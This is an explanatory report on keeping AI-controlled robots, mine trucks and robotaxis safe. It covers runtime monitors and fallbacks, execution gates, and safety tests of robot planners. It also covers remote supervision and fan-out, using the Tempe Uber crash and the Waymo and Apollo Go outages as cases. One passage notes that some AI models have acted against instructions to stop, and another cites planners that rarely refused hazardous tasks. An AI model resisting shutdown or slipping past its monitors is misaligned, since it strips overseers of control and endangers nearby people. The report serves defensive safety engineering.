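A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a plain-language instruction, and outputs a robot's movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was an early example. It produces each small movement of the arm as a short string of numbers, much as a chatbot produces words. Physical Intelligence followed with π0 in 2024 and π0.5 in 2025, and designed π0.5 to work in places that were not in its training data.

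*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* reports that by July 2026, these models and related advances had expanded robots' ability to handle objects, move around and interact with people. But laboratories commonly restrict the objects, the workspace and the length of the task, so good results there do not show that a robot is ready for a busy workplace. In a long task, an early misreading of the scene may become apparent only when the robot touches something. Checks designed for these models are recent. *Pre-VLA* (2026) proposes verifying actions before the robot carries them out.

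Ordinary language makes a robot easy to instruct but leaves out a lot. "Put the crate on the shelf" leaves out how much the shelf can hold and that somebody is crouching beside it. The survey calls this the semantic-physical gap and adds that the same command can have different physical consequences in different situations, so the command alone is not enough to judge whether an action is safe.

### Runtime assurance

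*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that careful design, testing and mathematical proof leave a gap even when combined, because a machine in the open world will meet situations that nobody anticipated. Engineers can cover some of that gap with runtime assurance, in which a simpler, checked safety system monitors a complex controller and overrides it at set limits.

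The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while a system was running. Both uses suit learned models well. On a mine truck heading for the edge of a dump, it would work like this:

1. The complex controller, here the learned model, chooses the steering and speed.
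2. A monitor measures the truck's position and speed many times a second. It calculates whether the truck could still stop before the edge if the model did the worst thing possible until the brakes engaged.
3. The switching rule takes control from the model as soon as the answer is about to become "no".
4. The fallback controller brakes in a straight line. It is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and it contains no learned parts.

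To stop the robot in time, the monitor needs only the location of the edge and how well the brakes work, not the reason the model is driving towards the edge. It needs its own way of locating the edge, because a monitor that relies on the model's processing of the camera images will miss the edge whenever the model does.

### Switching while the fallback can still recover

Suppose the truck is travelling at 10 metres a second (36 kilometres an hour). The fallback slows it by 2 metres a second every second, and the brakes engage one second after the monitor's reading. During that second the model could, at worst, accelerate the truck to 11 metres a second.

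| Stage | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The model is still in control | 10.5 × 1 | 10.5 m |
| The fallback brakes to a standstill | 11² ÷ (2 × 2) | 30.3 m |
| Total | | 40.8 m |

The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback at least 41 metres from the edge. If it switches at 35 metres, the truck goes over the edge at about 17 kilometres an hour, even though the fallback works as designed. A monitor that waits for clear evidence of danger, such as a wheel on soft ground, switches too late for any fallback to save the truck.

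In control engineering, a controller's region of attraction is the set of conditions from which it can bring a system back. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that this region also limits how freely the complex controller may act. If engineers can prove recovery only from a small region, the monitor has to intervene often. Their method recalculates the region for the current conditions and chooses between several fallback controllers. They report that it kept a mobile robot safe in path-following tests that included deliberate faults and a controller trained by imitation.

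The benefit would be large at the mine. If rain halves the braking, the switching distance grows from 41 to 71 metres. A monitor with one fixed distance would have to use 71 metres all year, while one that adjusts to the weather could allow trucks closer on dry days. However, the adjusting monitor would depend on detecting a wet road, and the Jimblebar collision happened after heavy rain, when nobody had imposed a speed restriction in response.

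Switching early causes needless stops. Suppose the trucks approach the edge 1,000 times a day, and the monitor needs to intervene once in 10,000 approaches but intervenes needlessly once in 100. The mine gets ten needless stops a day and one necessary stop every ten days. If each needless stop lasts five minutes, the mine loses 50 minutes of haulage a day, and the controller sees about 100 false alarms for every real one.

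Stopping is still the right choice, since a 1% chance of danger is far above the roughly one in 10,000 that justified braking for a possible obstacle. But a manager who sees only the lost haulage will want to reduce the switching distance. Slowing the approach is safer than shortening that distance, because at 5 metres a second the same calculation gives 14.5 metres instead of 41, which leaves room for a generous margin.

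The mine also has to decide when the model gets control back. If this happened as soon as the truck slowed down, the model could accelerate again, and control would keep switching back and forth. Jäger and colleagues describe a similar problem, called chattering, in safety filters, which correct commands instead of taking over control. Under the mine's authority table, the truck stays where it is until the controller orders a restart.

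### Updating the model without starting again

If the monitor and fallback keep the truck safe whatever the model does, the mine should be able to replace the model without repeating the whole safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, calls this the architecture's main attraction, because companies update learned models much faster than anyone can recertify a complete machine. But it argues that nobody has stated precisely the conditions under which this is possible, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them.

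The truck example shows one way this could go wrong. The 41 metres assumes the hardest acceleration the engine can deliver, so it holds for any model. If the engineers had instead used the hardest acceleration they had recorded from the current model, 0.2 metres per second every second, they would have got 36 metres and fewer false alarms. If an updated model then accelerated harder, 36 metres would be too short even though nobody had changed the monitor, because the argument for that distance relied on the old model's behaviour.

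The mine should therefore base the monitor's limits on what the truck can physically do, and try each update on one truck, in an area closed to people, before installing it on the rest. During this trial, the monitor's record can show that something has changed even if there has been no accident. For example, the monitor may have stepped in once in every 100 approaches with the old model and three times in every 100 with the new one.

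### Execution gates

A monitor that measures the distance to the edge does not check whether the truck should be at that dump. To control which tasks a robot takes on, engineers can put an execution gate between the planning software and the robot's moving parts. The planner has to request each action, and the gate allows, modifies or refuses it, or refers it to a person.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested such a gate on a simulated robot arm on a wheeled base. The robot had six registered skills, such as grasping an object, each with a description listing its risk level and required permissions. The gate applied different rules in four settings, including a workspace shared with people. After approving an action, the gate monitored the robot and could pause it or return it to an earlier safe position. Qin and colleagues ran 1,000 randomised trials for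 their main results and a separate test of human approval.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised requests blocked | 96.2% |
| Authorised requests wrongly blocked | 0% |
| Violations detected after an action had begun | 61.3% |
| People coming too close detected | 24.8% |
| High-risk requests without human approval blocked | 100% |

The last result is limited because the simulation drew each approval at random instead of asking a person. The gate refused every high-risk request that lacked an approval, and all of these requests went ahead when the researchers removed the check. But the test did not measure whether a person would approve the right requests. The Waymo car in Austin also waited for a human answer before passing the school bus, and the answer was wrong, so even a perfect gate would have let the car through.

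The detection figures also need care, because the 61.3% mostly reflects the probability the researchers chose for the gate noticing a violation in each setting. When they varied that probability from zero to one, detection rose from 0% to 96.4%. They explain that higher sensitivity would cause more false alarms but report no false-alarm rate for this part of the system, so a buyer could not use the results to choose how sensitive to make the gate.

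The figure for people who came too close was 24.8% because the gate was designed to check for people only in the shared workspace, the setting for between a quarter and a third of the trials. This would be a poor design for a real machine. Robert Williams died among storage racks where the machines normally worked without people, and a gate that checked only shared areas would not have checked for him.

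The experiment gives stronger support for monitoring the robot after an action starts. Two simpler gates, modelled on earlier designs, blocked the same number of unauthorised requests but detected no later violations because they checked only at the start. A check at the start can't protect someone who walks up to the robot once it is moving.

Gates also suit some robots better than others, because they need separate, named requests to inspect, whereas many vision-language-action models turn images directly into continuous motion. Qin and colleagues suggest limiting the speed and reach of robots run by these models, or having a planner call on learned skills through the gate. They also acknowledge that the gate can crash. If theirs does, it halts all actions, which is a sensible default for a truck but could make a robot that has to balance fall over.

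### Safety tests of robot models

A gate would matter less if the planner refused dangerous tasks by itself. Qin and colleagues cite SafeAgentBench, a set of tests for language models that plan a robot's tasks. The most cautious system refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks. Language models change quickly, so newer planners may do better. The low refusal rate is a good reason to test each planner before relying on it to refuse dangerous tasks, and to keep the gate even if the planner passes.

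A refusal rate can mislead on its own, because a robot that refused every task would score 100%. A completion rate can also mislead, because a delivery can count as a success even if the robot knocked someone over on the way. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends measuring capability and safety together and separating tasks that a robot completed safely from those it completed unsafely. A company choosing a robot should also ask how often it refuses harmless tasks, because staff will look for ways round a machine that keeps refusing.

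Tests of the planner also reveal little about the robot's movements. A robot may correctly accept a request to carry a box and then swing the box into someone's head. Deliberately introducing faults, as Jäger and colleagues did, is a better way to test movements. In an empty area, the mine could feed false images to a truck's learned model and check that the monitor still stops the truck in time. The results would become evidence in the truck's safety case.

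### Keeping the safeguards out of reach

In tests, some AI models have acted against instructions to stop. Engineers can design for this without knowing why it happens, by building a stop that bypasses the main computer and so does not depend on the model. The model must also be unable to change the monitor's limits, grant its own approvals or edit the record of what it did. On a truck, this means that the learned model can send steering and speed requests to the safety system but cannot install software on it.

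People can weaken safeguards too. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a US maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, and that it abruptly fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

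In Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a gash 6 millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also says that, in the same month it closed a large funding round, Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, adds allegations that Figure dropped a certification of the emergency stop and that employees stood close to the robots without barriers, training or reliable stop controls.

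Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court. Robotics & Automation News (2025) and Bloomberg Law covered the suit within days of its filing, before any court had examined the evidence.

The emergency-stop allegation matters most for the people who worked beside the robots, because without a reliable stop they would have had no way to halt a robot even if they saw the danger. It also has the weakest published support, since it rests on the blog's account of one side's complaint. A court could check much of what Gruendel alleges against force measurements and test records for the emergency stop, without deciding why Figure dismissed him.

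## Giving supervisors enough time and few enough machines

Even a reliable stop button helps only if the controller has time to press it. A controller may notice a danger too late even when watching a single truck, and one who is watching 20 may also be busy with another truck. A mine can estimate both problems in advance by adding up the seconds a person needs to respond and comparing the total with the seconds available.

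### A time budget for stopping a truck

A time budget lists every step between a danger appearing and the machine coming to rest. A remote stop has six steps: notice, understand, decide, act, transmit and stop. The table applies them to a mine truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, or 11.1 metres a second, whose brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The controller's times are invented, and they assume the controller is alert and already looking at the right part of the screen.

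| Step | What happens | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The controller sees a light vehicle standing on the haul road | 2.0 s | 22 m |
| Understand | The controller realises that the truck is heading for it and is not slowing down | 1.5 s | 17 m |
| Decide | The controller chooses to stop the truck instead of calling the driver | 1.0 s | 11 m |
| Act | The controller finds the truck's stop command and presses it | 0.7 s | 8 m |
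| Transmit | The picture travels to the control room and the command travels back | 0.3 s | 3 m |
| Stop | The brakes bring the truck to rest | 5.6 s | 31 m |
| Total | | 11.1 s | 92 m |

The first five steps take 5.5 seconds, and the truck travels 61 metres before it starts to slow down. An onboard protective stop that reacts in 0.3 seconds halts the truck in about 34 metres in total.

A faster radio link would hardly help, because the four human steps account for 5.2 of the 5.5 seconds. The remaining 0.3 seconds, for transmission, is realistic for a good link. Waymo reports a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way for its remote staff in the US and 250 for those abroad, so sending a picture and getting a reply typically takes about 0.3 seconds for US staff and 0.5 for staff abroad.

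The distances are longer in worse conditions. If the light vehicle is driving towards the truck at 40 kilometres an hour, the controller needs 215 metres and the protective stop needs 99. If the controller is on a call about another truck and looks up ten seconds late, the truck travels a further 111 metres.

### Hazards that cannot be left to a person

At 40 kilometres an hour, the truck takes 8.3 seconds to cover 92 metres, so the controller cannot prevent a collision with anything stationary that appears less than 8.3 seconds ahead. For the protective stop, the limit is 3.1 seconds.

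| Hazard | Warning at 40 km/h | What can prevent the accident |
|---|---|---|
| A light vehicle pulls out 30 metres ahead and stalls | 2.7 s | A lower speed or separate roads |
| A surveyor steps out from behind a stockpile 60 metres ahead | 5.4 s | A protective stop |
| A rock lies on the road, visible from 150 metres | 13.5 s | A protective stop, with an attentive controller as a backup |
| The truck's brakes fade on a long descent | Several minutes | The controller, if the truck reports the fading |
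| A storm approaches | An hour | The controller |

In the 30-metre case, even the protective stop is too slow, and the truck hits the light vehicle at about 15 kilometres an hour. If the mine limits trucks to 35 kilometres an hour wherever a vehicle could pull out at that distance, the truck stops about 3 metres short of the vehicle.

The controller is useful against hazards that take minutes to develop and need judgement. The mine should not rely on the controller to prevent accidents that develop within ten seconds, though an alert controller will sometimes do so. Air-defence crews face the same problem of limited time, with much faster objects.

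### How long people take to take over

The best evidence on how people react when an automated system fails comes from research on cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a warning or visible danger to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. This covers the first four steps of the time budget but not transmission or stopping.

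The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, each for a group of people under particular conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45. The standard deviation measures how much the group averages differed, not how much individuals differed within each group, so an engineer who treats 1.45 seconds as the spread between drivers will underestimate how slow some of them are.

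People also take longer when they don't need to hurry. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Across all the studies, groups in very urgent situations averaged 2.25 seconds, while those in low-urgency situations averaged 3.95 seconds.

Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives better evidence of what causes a delay.

| Condition | Effect on the average takeover time |
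|---|---|
| Holding a phone or another device | 1.33 s longer |
| Having had eyes closed, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s longer |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | 0.29 s longer |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s shorter |
| A warning sound, compared with a purely visual warning | 1.41 s shorter |

The results for closed eyes and warning sounds come from five or fewer studies each. Another analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covered 51 studies and found that takeover alerts cut takeover time by about 65%. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller reduction, 0.58 seconds, or roughly a fifth of their overall average.

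An engineer cannot simply put 2.72 seconds into a time budget. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, where nobody can get hurt, and only five used real cars. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of them had practised. Studies often left out participants who never responded, which makes the averages too short. The analysis also measured how quickly drivers responded, not how well, and some of the fastest braked or swerved dangerously.

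The slowest responses cause the accidents. Suppose a controller usually needs 3 seconds to respond but takes 10 on one occasion in 100. On that occasion the truck needs 142 metres to stop instead of 64, and a mine that plans for the average will have a collision. Zhang and colleagues write that their analysis cannot establish how much time is safe. Of the earlier reviews they cite, however, one called less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another called 10 seconds adequate. Those figures are for a driver who is sitting in the car and can feel it move, and a controller in a distant room may well need longer.

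### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber required the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road, keep her hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

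| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | Reclassifies her as a stationary vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will drive along the next lane | Still looking down |
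| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer round it, and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
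| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control, at 63 km/h | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system detected Herzberg in good time, but it erased the record of where she had been each time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

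Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. During that second, the system could check the danger or the operator could take over, but no alarm alerted the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the software allowed hard braking only if this would prevent the crash completely. It limited braking to 7 metres per second every second. Braking at that rate from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 63 to about 28 kilometres an hour, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

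According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. This estimate looks cautious, because the investigators appear to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds that the car needs to stop. At a steady speed, the car would cover its braking distance in about half that time, so the driver had roughly another second. Even with that second, the low end of the range is little more than the 2.25 seconds that groups averaged in urgent situations, so some attentive drivers might also have hit her.

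The car came with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled during tests because the radars might interfere with each other and the brake commands might conflict. Volvo, the manufacturer, simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British test with a dummy and a bicycle, the system also avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

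The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected her job, but Uber had also made her responsible for handling emergencies in one second, without an alert from its software.

### Why attention fades

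The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the road where the crash later happened. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

This was a deliberate breach of Uber's rules, but the NTSB also calls it a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should, usually because it seldom fails. She had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode, and nothing had happened on those trips to discourage her from looking at her phone.

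Researchers have found complacency in industrial monitoring simulations, air traffic control and aircraft accidents, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so making a machine more reliable can make its supervisor more likely to miss one. Attention also fades with time, even when there is no automation to trust. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

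The two effects need different remedies. Regular breaks and a change of task help with fatigue from watching, so a mine could rotate its controllers every half hour. Breaks do little for someone who has concluded that watching is pointless. Uber could have reviewed its camera recordings to find operators who had reached that conclusion, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely did.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two operators to one. A new tablet made it easier to record events, so one person could do both jobs. The NTSB points out that the second operator had also provided another pair of eyes and a reminder to the first to do their job. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began monitoring attentiveness in real time. This remedy is expensive, and a company that supervises thousands of cars remotely aims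 to use less than one person per car.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can supervise. In the early 2000s Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah, proposed a simple way to estimate it. Let *N* be the neglect time, for which a machine can work acceptably without attention, and *I* the interaction time, for which a person then has to deal with it. The estimate is

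fan-out = *N*/*I* + 1

If a mine truck runs for nine minutes between interventions and each intervention takes one minute, the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. The controller attends to each truck in turn while the other nine run, and returns to the first just as it needs another intervention.

This works only if no two trucks need help at the same time. But two may need it together, and then none for several minutes. If requests come at random and interventions vary in length, with the same averages as before, standard queueing theory predicts that a truck in a fleet of ten will wait about two minutes for its one minute of help. With five trucks, the wait falls to about half a minute. The controller of five trucks is busy less than half the time, which a manager may mistake for overstaffing.

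Interaction time is also easy to underestimate. A controller who turns to a truck has to work out where it is, what it is doing and why it stopped, and may have forgotten what the previous truck was doing by the time that one needs attention again. The engineer Missy Cummings and her colleagues later added waiting time to the estimate, including the time a machine waits because its operator has not noticed that it needs help, which gives a smaller fan-out than the original formula.

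### When the requests arrive together

Even the queueing calculation assumes that trucks develop problems independently. A dust storm can stop all ten at once. If each then needs one minute of the supervisor's attention, the tenth waits nine minutes, although the average number of requests over the month barely changes.

The effect is larger in a robotaxi fleet. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 vehicles. Waymo does not disclose how often its cars send requests for help, so the figures below are invented, except for those two totals.

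Suppose each request takes 30 seconds. The 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If every car asks once an hour, 50 requests arrive each minute and the agents are busy just over a third of the time. Then the traffic lights fail in a city with 1,000 of the cars, and each of those cars starts to ask every six minutes. Requests rise to 200 a minute, and the backlog grows by 60 every minute:

200 − 140 = 60

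After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait more than four minutes. If the power cut then ends and requests fall to 100 a minute, the agents reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute, so delays continue for another 15 minutes.

A real backlog would eventually level off, because a waiting car makes no further requests and the fleet has a limited number of cars. But a stationary car can block others, which then request help too, so longer waits can create more requests.

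### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that this is right. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout caused a spike in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller outages.

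According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager told city supervisors that the cars had coped with the early stages of the problem without much trouble, but by evening requests had overloaded the remote staff. Waymo then paused the service, told cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. We can't tell from this how many cars failed at dark signals, because one car can stop several times and for other reasons. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco described three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

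The city also struggled to reach the company. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and that one caller waited 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The surge that left cars blocking the road could therefore also delay a fire crew calling to have one moved.

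### What the critics said

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he argues that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Cummings, who had advised the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules on remote operations and for backup staff in a catastrophe.

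Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection but that regulators required one. He also said that less human involvement would be safer. CBS attributes the stoppages to the failure of the 5G network.

Lost connections may have stranded some cars, but they do not explain why dispatchers with a working phone line waited on hold. Overload explains both the hotline delays and the gradual worsening towards the evening. Riggs still has a point about the confirmations, because a car that can cross a dark junction safely without requesting confirmation adds nothing to the queue. But 7,000 crossings, some with human help, are not enough to show whether Waymo's cars can do so reliably.

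The law professor Bryant Walker Smith was more cautious about the cause. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* lists three possibilities, which he labels as speculation: the connections failed, the cars rejected the advice they received, or the company managed its queue badly. He warns that sorting requests poorly can cause worse delays than a staff shortage alone. Some of the stranded cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so agents would have had to free them in the right order, which is hard for a system that treats every car separately.

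Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a live traffic lane to wait for help counts as "level 4". On the industry's scale, a level 4 car can reach an acceptable state without a person, while a level 3 car may need one to take over. The distinction affects staffing because a company can accept long waits for help only if its cars wait somewhere safe.

Waymo gave its vehicles more information about power cuts and promised better emergency procedures. But Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company told the state regulator only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Its cars contributed to gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026)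 reports that the mayor then asked for state standards covering major events as well as emergencies.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis belonging to Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) estimates the Wuhan fleet in the hundreds, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* estimates it at more than 1,000. The stoppage may therefore have affected a tenth of the fleet or a much larger share.

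When Baidu's robotaxis failed in Wuhan, some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The doors opened, but traffic was passing on both sides and the passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger saw an on-screen message that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed an SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and then got out alone. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that others were stuck for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was hurt.

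The police blamed a "system failure" without explaining it. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that an automated message in one car mentioned a "network issue", and that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, considers a communication breakdown more likely. A Chinese commentary, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and followed a rule to stop where they were, and that several other vehicles hit them from behind. These details are plausible, but the commentary gives no source for them.

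In San Francisco, Waymo had too few people to answer its cars in time, and more staff would have helped. If the Wuhan cars did lose contact, remote staff could not have helped them, however many there were. A car without a connection has to reach a safe place using its own sensors, as the mine's trucks do when they lose the network at a junction. According to ifeng, the final draft of a mandatory Chinese standard requires cars to do this and forbids companies to rely on remote assistance when the connection is unstable.

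China reacted by suspending new robotaxi licences and preventing companies from adding cars to their fleets (Semafor, *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure*, 2026). San Vicente reports that the authorities lifted the suspension in July (*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*, 2026).

### Keeping the queue short

The simplest way to shorten the queue is for cars to send fewer requests. In the invented example, about 167 of the 200 requests a minute come from the city with the power cut. If one answer about a junction where the traffic lights are out served ten cars, those 167 could fall to about 17, and the total to around 50. But one wrong answer would then affect ten cars, and an employee's wrong answer has already sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin. Sharing answers is safest for facts that other cars can check, such as whether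 a traffic light is out, and is unsuitable for judgements about children at the roadside.

A company can also stagger the requests. Cars could ask before they reach the junction and wait in a side street, while a car blocking an ambulance goes to the front of the queue. The total work stays the same. The 70 agents would need more than 14 minutes to handle ten minutes of requests arriving at 200 a minute, so staggering works only if the cars have somewhere safe to wait.

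Reserve staff can help clear a backlog if they start work quickly. In the example, 100 agents could keep pace with 200 requests a minute, and 130 could also clear a backlog of 600 in ten minutes. But if the reserves take 20 minutes to start work, the backlog will have reached 1,200. A company therefore needs reserves who are already in the building and can leave their other tasks. It also needs a separate team for the emergency services' hotline, who stay on the hotline even when requests from the cars surge.

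Suspending service early is the most dependable of these measures, because it reduces requests without waiting for anyone to arrive. If a suspension cuts requests from 200 to 100 a minute, a queue of 60 cars clears in a minute and a half, but a queue of 600 takes 15 minutes. The suspension should be triggered automatically, for example when any car has waited more than a minute, because a manager who sees the lost fares and thinks the queue might still shrink will be tempted to wait. The drawback is that people lose their transport during an emergency, when some will need it to get home.

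The mine can base its staffing on the worst event that affects many trucks at once, instead of on the average workload. Suppose a dust storm stops every truck at the same time, and a truck blocking a junction must get help within three minutes. If a controller spends one minute on each truck, the fourth truck waits three minutes, so each controller can supervise at most four. If the trucks clear junctions by themselves before stopping, most can safely wait longer, and each controller can supervise more of them. When dust is forecast, the controller should park the trucks one by one before it arrives.

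## Preparing operators who fear the machine or trust it too much

A controller with only four trucks and plenty of time can still fail to stop one. Some operators see the danger but hold back because they fear what will happen if they act. Others do nothing because they assume the machine has the situation under control. Training must address both problems, and fixing one can cause the other. A new surveyor who hears every day how safe the trucks are may stop fearing them and also stop looking out for them.

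### Four fears

Operators may fear injury, breaking the machine, being blamed for a stop, and the consequences of overruling the automation. Each fear can lead them to do too little or too much. The table gives examples from the mine.

| Fear | Doing too little | Doing too much |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | A mechanic avoids the trucks and leaves a sensor dirty, or freezes when one moves | A surveyor stops every truck that comes into view |
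| Breaking the machine | The controller lets a truck with fading brakes carry on, because steering it into an earth bank would wreck it | A driver shuts the engine down at every unfamiliar noise |
| Blame for stopping | A contractor radios for permission while a truck drifts towards an edge | A shift boss switches off an obstacle sensor that keeps stopping trucks |
| Overruling the automation | The controller leaves a truck on an odd course in case it has detected something | A driver who has taken over hands the truck back before checking that it can cope |

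Switching off the sensor is probably the worst of these errors, because it leaves people unprotected without their knowledge.

Workers' accounts support some of this list. For *Exploring Fear and Hesitancy among Machine Tool Operators*, Lange, Buxbaum Conradi and colleagues interviewed developers, trainers and operators of machine tools and found three main reasons why operators hesitate at first: fear of injury, of damaging the machine and of failure. Fear of failure overlaps with fear of blame, although a person working alone can also fear failure. Lange and colleagues add that training concentrates on technical knowledge and neglects fear, so operators bring their fears onto the shop floor. Interviews like these can identify fears, but they do not show how common the fears are or which errors they lead to.

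Researchers at two Finnish universities collected written answers from 391 employees, mostly in Britain and the United States, about their fears of working with robots in future. All of them had worked with physical robots. Losing a job or having to change roles came up most often, with 165 mentions, followed by unreliability with 94. Safety, which included hacking and privacy, had 61. One common worry was that a robot would make a mistake and nobody would notice. Sixty-five people said they had no fears, although the question invited them to name some.

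None of the nine categories in the survey covered blame for stopping a robot or the consequences of overruling one. The question was about robots in general, so the respondents may not have been thinking about emergencies. The survey is more useful as a warning against generic reassurance, because telling mine staff only that the trucks are safe does not address the most common fear.

Reassurance may also be the wrong remedy for fear of injury. Other researchers studied a factory where people worked with robots that used nail guns, and concluded that knowledge, control and self-preservation were the keys to overcoming fear. On that view, a surveyor who has learned what the trucks can detect and has stopped one with a handset has better grounds for confidence than one who has only watched a safety film.

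### Bodily responses to a fast robot

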